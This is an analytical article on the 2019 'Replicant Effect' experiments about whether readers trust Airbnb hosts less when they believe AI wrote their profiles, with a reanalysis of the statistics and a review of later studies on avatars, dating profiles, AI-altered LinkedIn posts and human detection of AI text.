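# The 2019 "Replicant Effect" study of trust in Airbnb hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles

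## Setting up a test of trust in AI-written profiles

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three online experiments on whether readers trust an Airbnb host less if they believe AI wrote the host's profile. Participants who believed that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts as much as participants who believed the hosts had written them all. Participants who expected a mixture gave lower trust ratings to hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or looked AI-written. The researchers, Maurice Jakesch, Xiao Ma and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech and Megan French and Jeffrey Hancock of Stanford University, named this loss of trust the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans who live among real ones in the film *Blade Runner*.

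The study belongs to the wider subject of AI-mediated communication, in which people communicate with each other and an AI system changes, adds to or writes messages on a person's behalf. *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 article by Hancock, Naaman and Levy that shares its main title with the Airbnb paper, excludes assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which represent nobody, and the algorithms that rank news feeds. A host's profile fits the definition if an AI system writes or alters it, because it still represents the host to guests.

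In 2018 and 2019 most people encountered this kind of AI in their email. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) described a Google system that suggested short replies a user could send with one tap. It assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox by Gmail, one of Google's email apps. In *SUBJECT* (2018), Lambert announced Smart Compose, which suggested complete sentences as a person typed. Within months, Google reported in *Smart Compose comes to Pixel 3 and four new languages* that the feature was saving people from typing over 1 billion characters a week. Writing aids such as Grammarly corrected grammar. None of these products wrote a whole personal profile, which Hancock and colleagues listed among the things future systems would do. The Airbnb experiments therefore asked people to react to a tool somewhat more advanced than the ones they had.

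### Why Airbnb, and what theory predicted

Airbnb guests choose a stranger's home to sleep in, and since nearly every host has glowing reviews, they rely partly on what hosts write about themselves. *Self-disclosure and perceived trustworthiness of Airbnb host profiles* (Ma, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) had already measured perceived trustworthiness, meaning how trustworthy a reader judges a host to be, for the profiles of 1,200 hosts. Hosts with longer self-descriptions were trusted more, and the trust score predicted which host people chose. *Hospitable language inspires trust in Airbnb customers* (Morris, 2017) reports that talk of hospitality worked better than a life motto, which Airbnb had suggested hosts include. Ma and Hancock's team released its data, so the 2019 experiments could start with real texts, a rating scale and a known score for each profile.

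Readers agree moderately about how trustworthy a host's profile seems. In *A Computational Approach to Perceived Trustworthiness of Airbnb Host Profiles*, Ma, Neeraj and Naaman (2017) extended the dataset to 4,180 profiles and found an average correlation of 0.49 between pairs of raters, after adjusting for some raters giving higher scores overall. Raters agreed more about profiles at the extremes of trustworthiness than about those in the middle.

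The study drew its theory from research on how people form impressions online. According to the Hyperpersonal Model, readers who have only text to go on exaggerate what little they see. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, describes receivers who "fill in the blanks", and cites online daters who draw gross inferences about a person from spelling errors. Walther's warranting principle adds that readers give more credence to information that the person it describes could not easily manipulate. Similarly, Donath (2007), in *Signals in Social Supernets*, uses signaling theory to argue that a signal is reliable when people would lose more than they gain by faking it. Most self-descriptions are unreliable by this standard, since a false age is as easy to type as a true one. These theories don't settle whether AI authorship should raise or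 lower trust. Hancock and colleagues point out that readers might trust a generated profile more, because a computer's output can seem objective, or less, because they suspect manipulation.

### Human text under a false description

Real hosts wrote every profile in the three studies, and the researchers varied only what participants believed about the author. Because randomly assigned groups read identical texts, a gap in trust between them could not be due to wording or errors, as it might have been if the studies had compared hosts' own profiles with generated ones. Jakesch and colleagues also wanted to study how AI might affect communication in the future, and human prose could stand in for the output of more capable AI than was available at the time.

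Because AI did not actually write the profiles, the experiments cannot show how readers respond to real AI-generated text, a limit the paper acknowledges. Using human-written profiles may also have made the claim of AI authorship less believable. One host, an organic gardener with two cats, writes "My 17 year old dog left me a few years ago," which is an odd detail for software to produce.

To develop its cover story, the team surveyed 100 people on how they understood the words "AI", "algorithm" and "computer system", and tried out the whole procedure in a pilot experiment with 100 participants. In the final version, the instructions said that the lodging site offered hosts an AI system to make their profiles more attractive, which wrote the description from information the host entered. Participants then watched a 10-second demo video of a mock-up, in which a user entered the address of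 a Facebook profile and an animation showed the system producing an Airbnb text from it. In the AI group of Study 1, every profile also carried a label as a reminder.

A video gives all participants roughly the same idea of what the AI did, which the word "AI" alone would not. But the video shows an extreme case, in which the host contributes only a link, the software does all the writing, and the stated purpose is to look attractive to guests. The studies don't test profiles that a host drafts and a program then tidies.

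After the demo, participants answered questions about the system in their own words, and almost all the answers showed that they understood it had generated a profile. Study 3 added a multiple-choice question after the rating task, and only four people got it wrong. These checks tested whether participants understood and remembered what they had been told. It is harder to verify that they believed it, since a person could pass both checks and still doubt that software had written the profiles. At the end, the researchers revealed the deception and let participants withdraw their data.

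### Measuring trust

Participants imagined that they were travelling and that the person in the profile was offering to host them. They then rated three statements from 0 to 100. The statements were that the host keeps a clean, safe and comfortable household (ability), will be concerned about the guest's needs (benevolence), and will not intentionally harm, overcharge or scam the guest (integrity). The trust index is the mean of the three ratings.

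The index averages three ratings, so it can hide differences between participants. A hypothetical participant who gives a host 82 for ability, 74 for benevolence and 60 for integrity has an index of (82 + 74 + 60) / 3 = 72. A second participant who answers 60, 72 and 84 also has an index of 72, although the first doubts the host's honesty and the second doubts the host's ability.

The loss is probably small, because people who scored a host high on one statement tended to do so on the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of items move together and has a maximum of 1, was .86 in the first two studies and .87 in the third. The original scale of Ma and colleagues had six items, and the 2019 team cut it to one per dimension to reduce participants' fatigue. A more serious objection is that nobody in these experiments booked a room. Earlier research found that trust scores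 predict the choice of host, which gives some reason to think the ratings matter for behavior, but Jakesch and colleagues did not test that link for profiles that readers attribute to AI.

### What each study varied

Study 1 compared a group who believed that hosts had written all ten profiles with a group who believed that AI had written them all. Study 2 used a mixed-source environment, in which participants believed that AI had written some profiles and people had written others. The researchers did not say which profiles, or how many, came from the AI. They asked each participant to give every profile an AI score from 1 (definitely human-written) to 6 (definitely AI-generated). Study 3 randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions.

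| Study and group | What participants believed | Labels on profiles | AI score before trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, control | Hosts wrote all profiles | None | No |
| Study 1, treatment | AI wrote all profiles | Reminder of the AI system on every profile | No |
| Study 2, everyone | AI wrote some, hosts wrote others | None | Yes |
| Study 3, control | Hosts wrote all profiles | None | No |
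| Study 3, unlabeled | AI wrote some, hosts wrote others | None | No |
| Study 3, labeled | AI wrote some, hosts wrote others | "Generated profile" or "regular profile" | No |
| Study 3, primed | AI wrote some, hosts wrote others | None | Yes |

Study 2 alone is weak evidence that suspecting a profile is AI-written causes distrust. It had no control group, and participants decided for themselves which profiles looked like AI. They might have rated a profile as AI-written because they already distrusted the host. Asking for the AI score first could also have made them suspicious when they otherwise would not have been.

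Study 3 addresses these worries fairly directly. The unlabeled group never gave AI scores, so being asked for them could not have caused a drop in trust. Uncertainty about the source could not explain a drop in the labeled group, whose members did not have to guess which profiles were AI-written. The control group rated the same profiles but believed hosts had written them all, so its ratings provide a baseline for each text.

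### Choosing the profiles

For Studies 1 and 2, the researchers took ten profiles from the 2017 dataset, all between 37 and 58 words long. Longer profiles earn more trust, so they kept the range narrow to limit the effect of length. Five of the profiles came from the top 5% on trust in the earlier ratings and five from the bottom 5%. The researchers call this split the profile's baseline trustworthiness, and they used it to see whether suspicion of AI hurts a highly trusted host more than a less trusted one. In one high-trust profile, the managers of several rental homes promise to be available throughout the stay. In one low-trust profile, a songwriter introduces himself and his brother as "very laid-back dudes".

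With only ten texts, a quirk in any one of them could sway the result, so for Study 3 the team drew 100 new profiles at random from the same dataset. They kept the same length restriction but now used only profiles of average trustworthiness, within half a standard deviation of the mean. They recruited 80 people to give AI scores to 16 profiles each. After discarding uniform or incomplete answers, they had 945 scores, between nine and ten per profile. The 15 profiles with the highest mean scores became the AI-like set, and the 15 with the lowest became the human-like set. Each participant in Study 3 then rated five profiles from each set in random order.

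Sorting the profiles in advance removes the circularity of Study 2, since the raters who judged a text AI-like were not the people who later judged its host. But in the labeled condition, the "generated profile" label appeared only on AI-like texts and the "regular profile" label only on human-like ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to a warm, chatty profile with an AI label, which is what they would see if disclosure became routine and AI wrote well.

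### Participants and exclusions

All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were adults in the United States who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, and they earned $1.20 for about six minutes' work. Nobody could take part in more than one of the three studies.

The researchers then dropped participants who failed either of two attention tests, whose median time per profile was under five seconds, or who gave nearly the same rating throughout. They also dropped anyone whose average trust rating was more than two standard deviations from the mean of all participants' averages.

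- Study 1 recruited 527 people and kept 389.
- Study 2 recruited 286 and kept about 197. The paper reports 89 exclusions "out of 285", one fewer than it recruited, but its regression rests on 1,970 ratings, which at ten per person makes 197.
- Study 3 recruited 323 and kept 208, or about 52 per condition if the groups were of equal size.

Losing between a quarter and a third of a sample, and slightly more in Study 3, is a serious drawback. The attention and speed tests make sense because careless clicking adds noise. Excluding people with outlying average ratings is harder to defend in a study of trust, because it would remove a participant who distrusted every host after hearing about the AI system. Exclusions after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable. Jakesch and colleagues cited this risk as a reason for keeping the four people who failed the last check in Study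 3, but it also applies to the 115 they had already removed.

Other researchers can examine the effect of these decisions because the team posted its data and analysis code on GitHub and the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The team also preregistered the experiments, and for Study 3 it recorded the full design and hypotheses before collecting any data. It predicted that AI-like profiles would receive lower trust ratings in the mixed-source conditions, with or without labels, than in the control group.

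## Reading the results of the three experiments

In Study 1, hosts received an average trust rating of 66.64 out of 100 both from people who believed that AI had written every profile and from people who believed that the hosts had written them. The two groups also gave individual hosts similar ratings. For instance, the managers of several rental homes scored 78.1 in the AI group and 78.3 in the control group. Participants were responding to the texts, because hosts with a high baseline averaged 75.4 and hosts with a low baseline averaged 57.8. People who trust others in general gave somewhat higher ratings, and people with a favorable attitude to AI gave very slightly higher ones.

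Jakesch and colleagues conclude that readers trust hosts in an all-AI system as much as hosts who write for themselves. They found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not show that the groups were equal. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a real effect can produce a non-significant result if the sample is small or the data are noisy. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes how researchers can address this problem. They choose the smallest difference that would matter to them, then run two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The Airbnb paper reports no such test.

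Study 3 allows a rough estimate of how the test would have come out. Participants' personal averages in that study had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the same was true of the 389 people in Study 1, and the two groups were about the same size, the difference between the group averages has a standard error (the typical error from sampling one set of people rather than another) of about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.4 to +2.4, so Study 1 is good evidence against a loss of five or ten points but weak evidence against a loss of one or two.

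Averages from separate groups are also hard to compare, because people tend to rate things against the other things in front of them. Someone who reads ten supposedly AI-written profiles has no human-written one for comparison, and might give the best an 80 and the worst a 50 whatever they think of AI.

### Suspicion and distrust in Study 2

When participants expected a mixture, they gave less trust to the hosts whose profiles they suspected. Jakesch and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each trust rating from the AI score, the profile's baseline trustworthiness and the interaction of the two, meaning the amount by which the effect of one changes with the level of the other. For a high-baseline host, each step up the AI score went with 2.51 points less trust. The interaction was +1.68, so for a low-baseline host each step went with a loss of only 2.51 − 1.68 = 0.83 points. From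 a score of 1 to a score of 6 there are five steps:

- high baseline: 5 × 2.51 = about 12.6 points less trust
- low baseline: 5 × 0.83 = about 4.2 points less trust

Hosts who would otherwise have made a good impression therefore had the most to lose. Perhaps the low-baseline hosts had already put readers off, so suspicion of AI added little.

The researchers got similar coefficients when they repeated the analysis with a model that allows for each person's general level of rating, and again with measures of general trust and attitude to AI. These checks matter because a person who is suspicious of everything might give all ten profiles a high AI score and a low trust rating, which would create a correlation even if no reader treated one host differently from another.

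None of these checks shows whether suspicion lowered trust in the host or distrust prompted the suspicion. Disapproval does prompt suspicion in other settings. *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, a study of Twitter profiles summarized by the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), found that supporters of one American party tended to suspect that content from the other side came from bots. Dibia (2026) observed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that some Amazon customers use "AI-generated" simply as a complaint about shallow writing.

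Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, set out four ways in which liking a work and believing that a human made it can become linked. All of them have a counterpart in Study 2:

- Believing that AI wrote the profile lowers trust in the host. This is what the Replicant Effect requires.
- Distrust of the host serves as evidence that AI wrote the profile.
- Some feature of the text, such as disjointed sentences, makes the writing seem mechanical and the host seem careless.
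- Having just called a profile AI-generated, a participant gives a trust rating that seems consistent with that answer.

Changing the order of the questions would not separate these possibilities. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which readers rated each poem before judging who had written it. Each extra point of quality on a seven-point scale was still associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that readers judged the poem to be human-written. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have to manipulate either the belief or the liking to find out which affects the other.

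Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, used jokes to show how misleading a correlation between ratings and guesses about authorship can be. In their first experiment, 43 people rated jokes from 0 to 5 and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them. Human-written jokes averaged 3.16 when participants thought them definitely human and 1.28 when they thought them definitely AI. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned the labels, and each human-written joke appeared under both labels equally often. The jokes averaged 2.83 with a human label and 2.77 with an AI label, and a Bayesian analysis favored no difference. Participants in the first experiment had apparently guessed that AI wrote the jokes they disliked.

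A host's decision to let software write a personal description might reveal something about the host, whereas a joke can be funny whoever wrote it. Even so, the joke experiments make it unsafe to read the 12.6 points as the effect of suspicion on trust.

### Rebuilding the averages of Study 3

Study 3 can support a causal claim because it used random assignment and pretested profiles. The paper reports regression coefficients and only a few of the group averages, but the other averages can be calculated by adding the coefficients. In the control group, human-like profiles averaged 69.32, and AI-like profiles scored 1.81 more. For AI-like profiles in the primed group, the condition coefficient is 0.09 and the interaction coefficient is −4.98, so the average is 69.32 + 1.81 + 0.09 − 4.98 = 66.24. This matches the average the paper reports for that group. The table below shows the same calculation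 for every group.

| Group | AI-like profiles | Change from control | Human-like profiles | Change from control | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 71.1 | – | 69.3 | – | – |
| Unlabeled | 70.3 | −0.9 | 71.5 | +2.2 | −3.10 |
| Labeled | 68.7 | −2.4 | 71.3 | +2.0 | −4.35 |
| Primed | 66.2 | −4.9 | 69.4 | +0.1 | −4.98 |

The interaction is the change in trust for AI-like profiles minus the change for human-like ones. In the primed group, nearly all of the interaction comes from a fall in trust for AI-like profiles. In the labeled group, that fall accounts for a little over half. In the unlabeled group, most of the interaction comes from a rise in trust for human-like profiles. None of the rises is statistically significant.

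The preregistered hypothesis was only about the fall in trust. Comparisons between groups of about 52 people are imprecise, with standard errors of around 2.5 points in the model that allows for differences between people. The falls of 0.9 and 2.4 points are smaller than one standard error. The primed group's fall of 4.9 points is about two standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance. The hypothesis as preregistered therefore gets some support when participants have to think about AI authorship before each rating, and very little otherwise.

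The paper bases its argument on the interactions, with good reason. A group that happened to contain generous raters would score both types of profile higher, so the generosity would cancel out when the two types were compared. If the unlabeled group was generous by about two points, which could easily happen by chance, the true loss for AI-like profiles was closer to 3.1 than to 0.9.

The other possibility is that the rise for human-like profiles was real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews labeling research and describes an "implied truth effect", in which items without a warning gain credibility when other items carry one. Something similar could happen when readers expect AI-written profiles and see one that seems obviously human. If so, a mix of human-like and AI-like profiles would shift trust between hosts and need not reduce it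 overall. Averaged over both types of profile, trust was 70.2 in the control group, 70.9 in the unlabeled group, 70.0 in the labeled group and 67.8 in the primed group. These averages fit that explanation, but they are too imprecise to distinguish it from chance differences in how generous the raters were.

The evidence is weakest for the unlabeled group. Its interaction is not significant in the simpler regression, which treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. It is significant at the 5% level in the multilevel model, which gives each participant their own starting point. The multilevel model suits these data better, so the result deserves some weight, but the margin is narrow (3.10 points with a standard error of 1.43). The paper also reports a preregistered analysis of variance for the interaction, F(1, 1966) = 4.534 with p < 0.001, which cannot be right as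 printed. Four conditions and two profile types give 3 degrees of freedom, not 1, the 1966 matches Study 2's regression, and the printed F corresponds to a p of about 0.03.

The effects may be small partly because the AI-like profiles did not look much like AI writing. Participants in the primed group gave them an average AI score of 3.56, just above the midpoint of 3.5, and gave the human-like profiles 2.77. The difference is reliable but is less than one step on the scale. Most readers were probably unsure about most of the profiles.

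### How much of the gap does belief explain?

The largest contrast in the paper is in the primed group. Profiles participants called definitely human-written averaged 78.29 on trust, compared with 61.72 for those they called definitely AI-generated, a gap of 16.6 points. Trust reached its lowest level at an AI score of 4, the first score on the AI side of the scale, and did not fall further as participants became more certain that a profile was AI-generated.

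These numbers are correlational in the same way as Study 2's. The researchers randomly assigned people to the primed group, but they did not assign the scores people then gave.

Participants in the labeled group did not have to guess who wrote each profile, so their ratings help test whether belief about authorship caused the whole 16.6-point gap. If it did, the labels should have produced a gap of about the same size, but the interaction was 4.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 7.4. Some participants may have doubted the labels, which would shrink the effect. Even so, most of the 16.6-point gap probably reflects whatever led readers to call a profile AI-generated.

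The labeled group's results also don't isolate the effect of a label, because the AI-like texts that carried the "generated profile" label might have aroused suspicion without it. The unlabeled group gives an estimate of that suspicion, and the labeled group's interaction was only 1.3 points larger, less than one standard error. Jakesch and colleagues write that labels and AI scores strengthened the Replicant Effect. The averages point in that direction, but the differences between the three mixed-source conditions are too small to establish it.

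### Why a mixture might lower trust

The researchers first considered uncertainty as an explanation, since people might distrust a host because they cannot tell who wrote the profile. Jakesch and colleagues rejected this explanation because the interaction persisted in the labeled group, where participants did not have to guess. This reasonably suggests that the effect does not depend on uncertainty, though uncertainty could still add to distrust when profiles are unlabeled.

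The researchers prefer an explanation based on salience, or how much readers notice the source of a profile. When all profiles have the same source, it doesn't help readers tell hosts apart, so they ignore it. When the sources are mixed, the source becomes a cue, which the Hyperpersonal Model predicts readers will overinterpret.

The researchers also use the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people either rely on rules of thumb (the peripheral route) or think carefully about the information in front of them (the central route). Participants in Study 1 may have judged the profiles by their usual social cues without considering the source, while the mixture of supposedly AI-written and human-written profiles may have made others read more carefully and count the source against the host.

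The two accounts are hard to accept in full together, because in one, readers jump to conclusions from small cues, and in the other, they think more carefully than usual. Salience alone also doesn't easily explain Study 1, where trust didn't drop even though every profile in the AI group carried a reminder of the AI system. Study 1 lacked a difference in source between one host and the next.

Participants' comments suggest why that difference might count against a host. They rarely called generated profiles inaccurate, but they often said the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and several resented the host for using the tool. One called such profiles handy "but also a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. Using the system wouldn't make a host look lazier than others if every host on the site used it, but when only some do, it looks like a choice, and guests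 may take it as a sign of how well the host cleans. The experiments did not vary whether hosts had a choice, so this remains a guess.

The comments also show what participants thought AI writing looked like. Dipietro (2019), in *AI-generated profiles?*, quotes Jakesch as saying that participants took serious spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and "disjointed or senseless" text as a sign of AI. Personal details and a colloquial style also seemed human, while lists of irrelevant facts seemed mechanical. Several of these cues could affect trust even if readers never thought about AI, since a host who writes a senseless profile may seem risky anyway. Spelling mistakes probably make a host look human but also careless.

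Jakesch and colleagues say they did not directly test any theory of the mechanism. They also did not include both an all-AI condition and a mixed condition in one experiment, although their central claim is that distrust arises only in the mixture. That claim depends on comparing Study 1 with two later experiments, which had different participants and, in Study 3, different profiles. Study 1 could also detect only a drop in the overall level of trust, while the evidence from Study 3 is mainly a change in how hosts compare with each other. The labeled group's 2.4-point fall is about as large as the drop that Study 1 could have missed. A direct test would randomly assign people to all-human, all-AI and mixed sets of the same profiles, and compare each profile's ratings across the three.

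The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one kind of marketplace, could not know how real systems would identify AI-written profiles, and did not measure bookings. Ma and colleagues found that the link between trust scores and the choice of host was strongest for shorter profiles, and the 2019 profiles were all under 60 words. But a difference of three to five points on a 100-point scale might change which of two similar hosts a guest picks, or it might matter little compared with the price and the photographs.

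## Repeating the test with other media and real AI text

In April 2019, shortly before the team presented the paper at a conference in Glasgow, the news site Phys.org ran a Cornell release by Dipietro under the headline "AI-generated profiles? Airbnb users prefer a human touch". The headline fits only the mixed-source result. The release also reported the all-AI result but did not mention the labels in Study 3.

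The paper has since become a standard citation for the idea that people are trusted less when they seem to have used AI to write. Researchers cite it in work on legal advice, text messages, social media, book reviews and photographs of faces. They often leave out that the study found this effect only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

### What "Replicant Effect" came to mean

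*Social Media Clones* (2025) says the effect is that people mistrust Airbnb profiles more when they perceive them as AI-generated, and does not mention a mixture. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, define it as a decrease in trust when someone suspects that AI was involved, although Naaman helped coin the term. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) says the distrust arises "particularly in mixed environments", where the 2019 paper had said "only". *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) distinguishes the all-AI results from the mixed ones, and notes that people may see AI differently on a business platform than on social media. But it describes the profiles as AI-generated, when hosts had written them all.

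If suspicion of AI lowers trust wherever it occurs, guests would trust hosts less on a site where everyone used AI than on one where nobody did. On the 2019 account, guests would trust both groups of hosts about equally.

Dibia, writing about book reviews in September 2026, also describes the trust penalty as arising when human and AI texts are mixed, but limits it to settings where readers are uncertain who wrote a text. Study 3 doesn't support that limit, because the effect persisted when labels removed the uncertainty.

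The October 2026 paper *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* states the finding accurately. It also points out that experiments in which people made every item can estimate the effect of a label, but not the effect of the item's real source, because that source never varies. The paper adds that these designs cannot produce a label that contradicts the item. That isn't quite right, since every "generated profile" label in Study 3 was false, but the Airbnb team could not compare false AI labels with true ones.

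Direct replications are scarce. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications, and its entry for Jakesch and colleagues lists one attempt, with a mixed outcome. The source given is *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), which covers 176 replications by students in a Stanford methods course. But the quoted result concerns accuracy, which the Airbnb paper does not report, so the entry may belong to another study. Boyce and colleagues judged 49% of the students' replications successful. They also cite an earlier analysis in which interactions replicated less often than simple effects, and the Replicant Effect depends on an interaction.

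### Video calls with retouching and avatars

In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) randomly assigned people to a uniform or a mixed set of videos, a comparison the Airbnb experiments lacked. Hancock and Jakesch had both worked on the 2019 paper, so the team is only partly independent.

The videos came from a research database in which 80 people talk to a webcam about someone they know, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The researchers placed each clip in a Microsoft Teams window and made three versions:

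- the original recording
- a retouched version, with smoother skin, adjusted lighting and a virtual background
- an avatar version, in which an animated character designed to resemble the speaker took the speaker's place

They recruited 2,000 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to two designs. Participants in the uniform design saw six clips of the same version, while those in the mixed design saw two clips of each version. Half of the clips contained lies. After each clip, participants said whether the speaker was lying, how confident they were, and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. The table shows trust and confidence converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means "moderately" trustworthy or confident.

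| Version | Trust, uniform | Trust, mixed | Confidence, uniform | Confidence, mixed | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0 | 49.9 | 56 | 57 | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Retouched | 50.4 | 47.7 | 57 | 55.6 | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| Avatar | 48.5 | 41.9 | 55 | 52.9 | 54.1% | 53.4% |

Avatars lowered trust in speakers by 2.5 points in the uniform design and 8 points in the mixed design. In the statistical model, the extra drop in the mixed design was about 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 8. Retouching lowered trust by about 2 points in the mixed design and had no detectable effect in the uniform design, but the difference between those two results was not statistically significant.

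This experiment gives better evidence that a mixture matters than anything in the 2019 paper. It also bears on whether human-like profiles gain trust when readers see them beside AI-like ones, which Study 3 left open. Speakers in the original videos gained no trust from appearing beside avatars, so the mixture lowered trust overall.

Avatars lost a little trust even when everyone had one, so the uniform design did not reproduce the null result of Study 1. The loss was about a tenth of a standard deviation. On the Airbnb trust index that would be a little under 2 points, which Study 1 was too imprecise to rule out. The video result is also somewhat uncertain because the researchers had planned for 1,000 participants and doubled the sample after seeing that differences in accuracy were smaller than expected. They argue that this created no risk of false positives because accuracy never changed,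 but that doesn't address the uniform loss of trust, where p was .032 and the unplanned extension could have made the difference. The objection doesn't affect the loss in the mixture, which is more than ten standard errors from zero.

It is unclear whether AI had much to do with this result. The Airbnb experiments changed only what readers believed, whereas an avatar removes the speaker's face. One participant wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars", and explained that such people hide behind anonymity. That complaint is about concealment and might apply equally to someone in a mask. An avatar may also look worse after a real face. Testing a mixture of good and poor webcams could show whether a similar effect occurs without AI.

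Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain the result with Expectancy Violations Theory, which holds that people judge others less favorably when they don't look or behave as people are expected to. A mixture makes these violations easier to notice. This is close to the salience explanation in the 2019 paper, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simple contrast between one clip and the next.

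Participants did not call avatar users liars more often than people in original videos. They judged between 57.6% and 61.5% of statements true in every condition, and their accuracy stayed just above the 50% expected from guessing. The study could have detected a change in accuracy of three to five percentage points but not of one or two. The evidence people said they used did change. The share who named gaze and eye contact as an influence fell from 42% with original videos to 17% with avatars, while the share who named fluent speech rose from 33% to 52%.

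So people can trust a speaker less without believing the speaker less, much as participants' comments in the Airbnb experiments had suggested.

### Dating profiles

Wu and Kelly studied the same question in online dating in 2020, and Kadoma and colleagues list it among the settings where researchers have shown the Replicant Effect. Kadoma and colleagues define the effect broadly, so their list does not establish that a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles was necessary.

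Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, reversed the Airbnb deception by passing off AI writing as human. Their 307 participants answered ten personal questions, then read the answers of a supposed "perfect match". ChatGPT had written all the match's answers, and the text was the same whether the researchers described the match as a human or as an AI. The researchers expected people to feel closer to the supposed human, but they found no significant difference in closeness or romantic interest. Both depended instead on how good and how human-like the answers seemed to participants.

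This experiment tested something different from the Replicant Effect, so the two results only appear to conflict. The AI was the potential partner, not a tool someone used to communicate on their behalf, so readers had no person to judge as lazy or insincere for using it. Participants also read about only one match, so they could not compare human-written and AI-written profiles. The experiment measured closeness rather than willingness to trust someone with your safety or money. The most similar Airbnb experiment, if any, is Study 1, which also found no difference.

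### LinkedIn posts that AI really altered

People now commonly write a draft and ask a model to improve it. The Airbnb experiments did not test this case, but Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) did so with real AI text in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*.

The researchers took six LinkedIn posts written before 2020, and so without today's chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial system, and Gemma3:4b, a small model that ran on a local computer, each rewrote every post under four different instructions, producing 48 altered posts. The instructions ranged from a plain request to refine the post to one that also asked for a new idea. Each of 214 participants, including 20 from a pilot, rated one original and three altered posts without being told that AI was involved. The researchers asked who had written the posts only after participants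 had rated them.

Altered posts scored 0.016 points higher than originals on a 1-to-5 trustworthiness scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.093 to +0.125, which is evidence against an average loss of more than about 2% of the scale's range. The researchers had predicted that clearer writing would raise trust, but they found no sign of that. Six posts is a small sample, though, and ratings varied far more from post to post than between original and altered versions.

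Participants trusted posts altered by Claude 0.18 points more than posts altered by Gemma. They also trusted posts with an added idea 0.23 points more than posts the models had only refined. This is slightly worrying, because the model had made up the added idea and the human author had never checked it.

Participants identified the source correctly in 49.1% of their judgments. Joos and colleagues describe this as near chance and conclude that readers cannot detect the alteration. Their counts suggest a weaker conclusion. The 49.1% treats "don't know" as a wrong answer, and three quarters of the posts were altered, so guessing would not produce 50% in any simple way. It is more informative to compare how often readers suspected each type of post:

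- altered posts: 276 of 642 judgments, or 43%, said AI
- original posts: 48 of 214 judgments, or 22%, said AI

Readers suspected altered posts almost twice as often as originals, but they usually assumed a human author and missed more than half of the alterations. Asking a model not to sound like AI didn't help. Readers flagged 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% of the posts that models had simply refined.

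None of this refutes the Replicant Effect, which requires readers to believe that AI wrote some of the texts. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that their participants had little reason to wonder about authorship. That may be only partly true in 2026, when many LinkedIn users must know that others write with AI. Afterwards, 64% of participants said that whether a post sounded like AI had affected their ratings, and those who said so tended to rate altered posts lower than originals. But they answered this after a task about detecting AI, which may have affected their memory, and the researchers did not control who became suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that polishing a post with AI does little to lower its ratings on average when nobody mentions AI.

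### Who falls under suspicion

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman tested whether readers can recognize profiles that AI really wrote. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions for job, dating and lodging sites, some from real users and some from GPT-2 or GPT-3, language models that preceded ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source with 50% to 52% accuracy. For lodging profiles, the closest match to the Airbnb study, accuracy was 52.2%. Paying participants for correct answers did not raise accuracy much above chance, and neither did giving them immediate feedback.

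Their mistakes were not random. Participants agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce, which suggests that they shared some of the same wrong ideas about AI writing. The researchers compared the features that made readers suspect AI with those that actually predicted it:

- Nonsense and repetition made readers suspect AI, and were in fact more common in AI text.
- Grammatical problems, long words and unusual word pairs also made readers suspect AI, but were more common in human text.
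- Contractions made a text seem human, though AI used them more.
- Talk of family and the use of "I" made a text seem human, but did not predict who had written it.

Mistakes seemed human to participants in 2019. By 2023 readers disagreed, with some attributing bad grammar to human error and others to a machine that wrote poorly.

The team then used these shared ideas to choose AI-written profiles that readers would probably take for human. Readers judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. If suspicion does lower trust, a host who writes formally could therefore lose readers' trust without having used AI, while a host whose software adds a contraction and a mention of the children could keep it.

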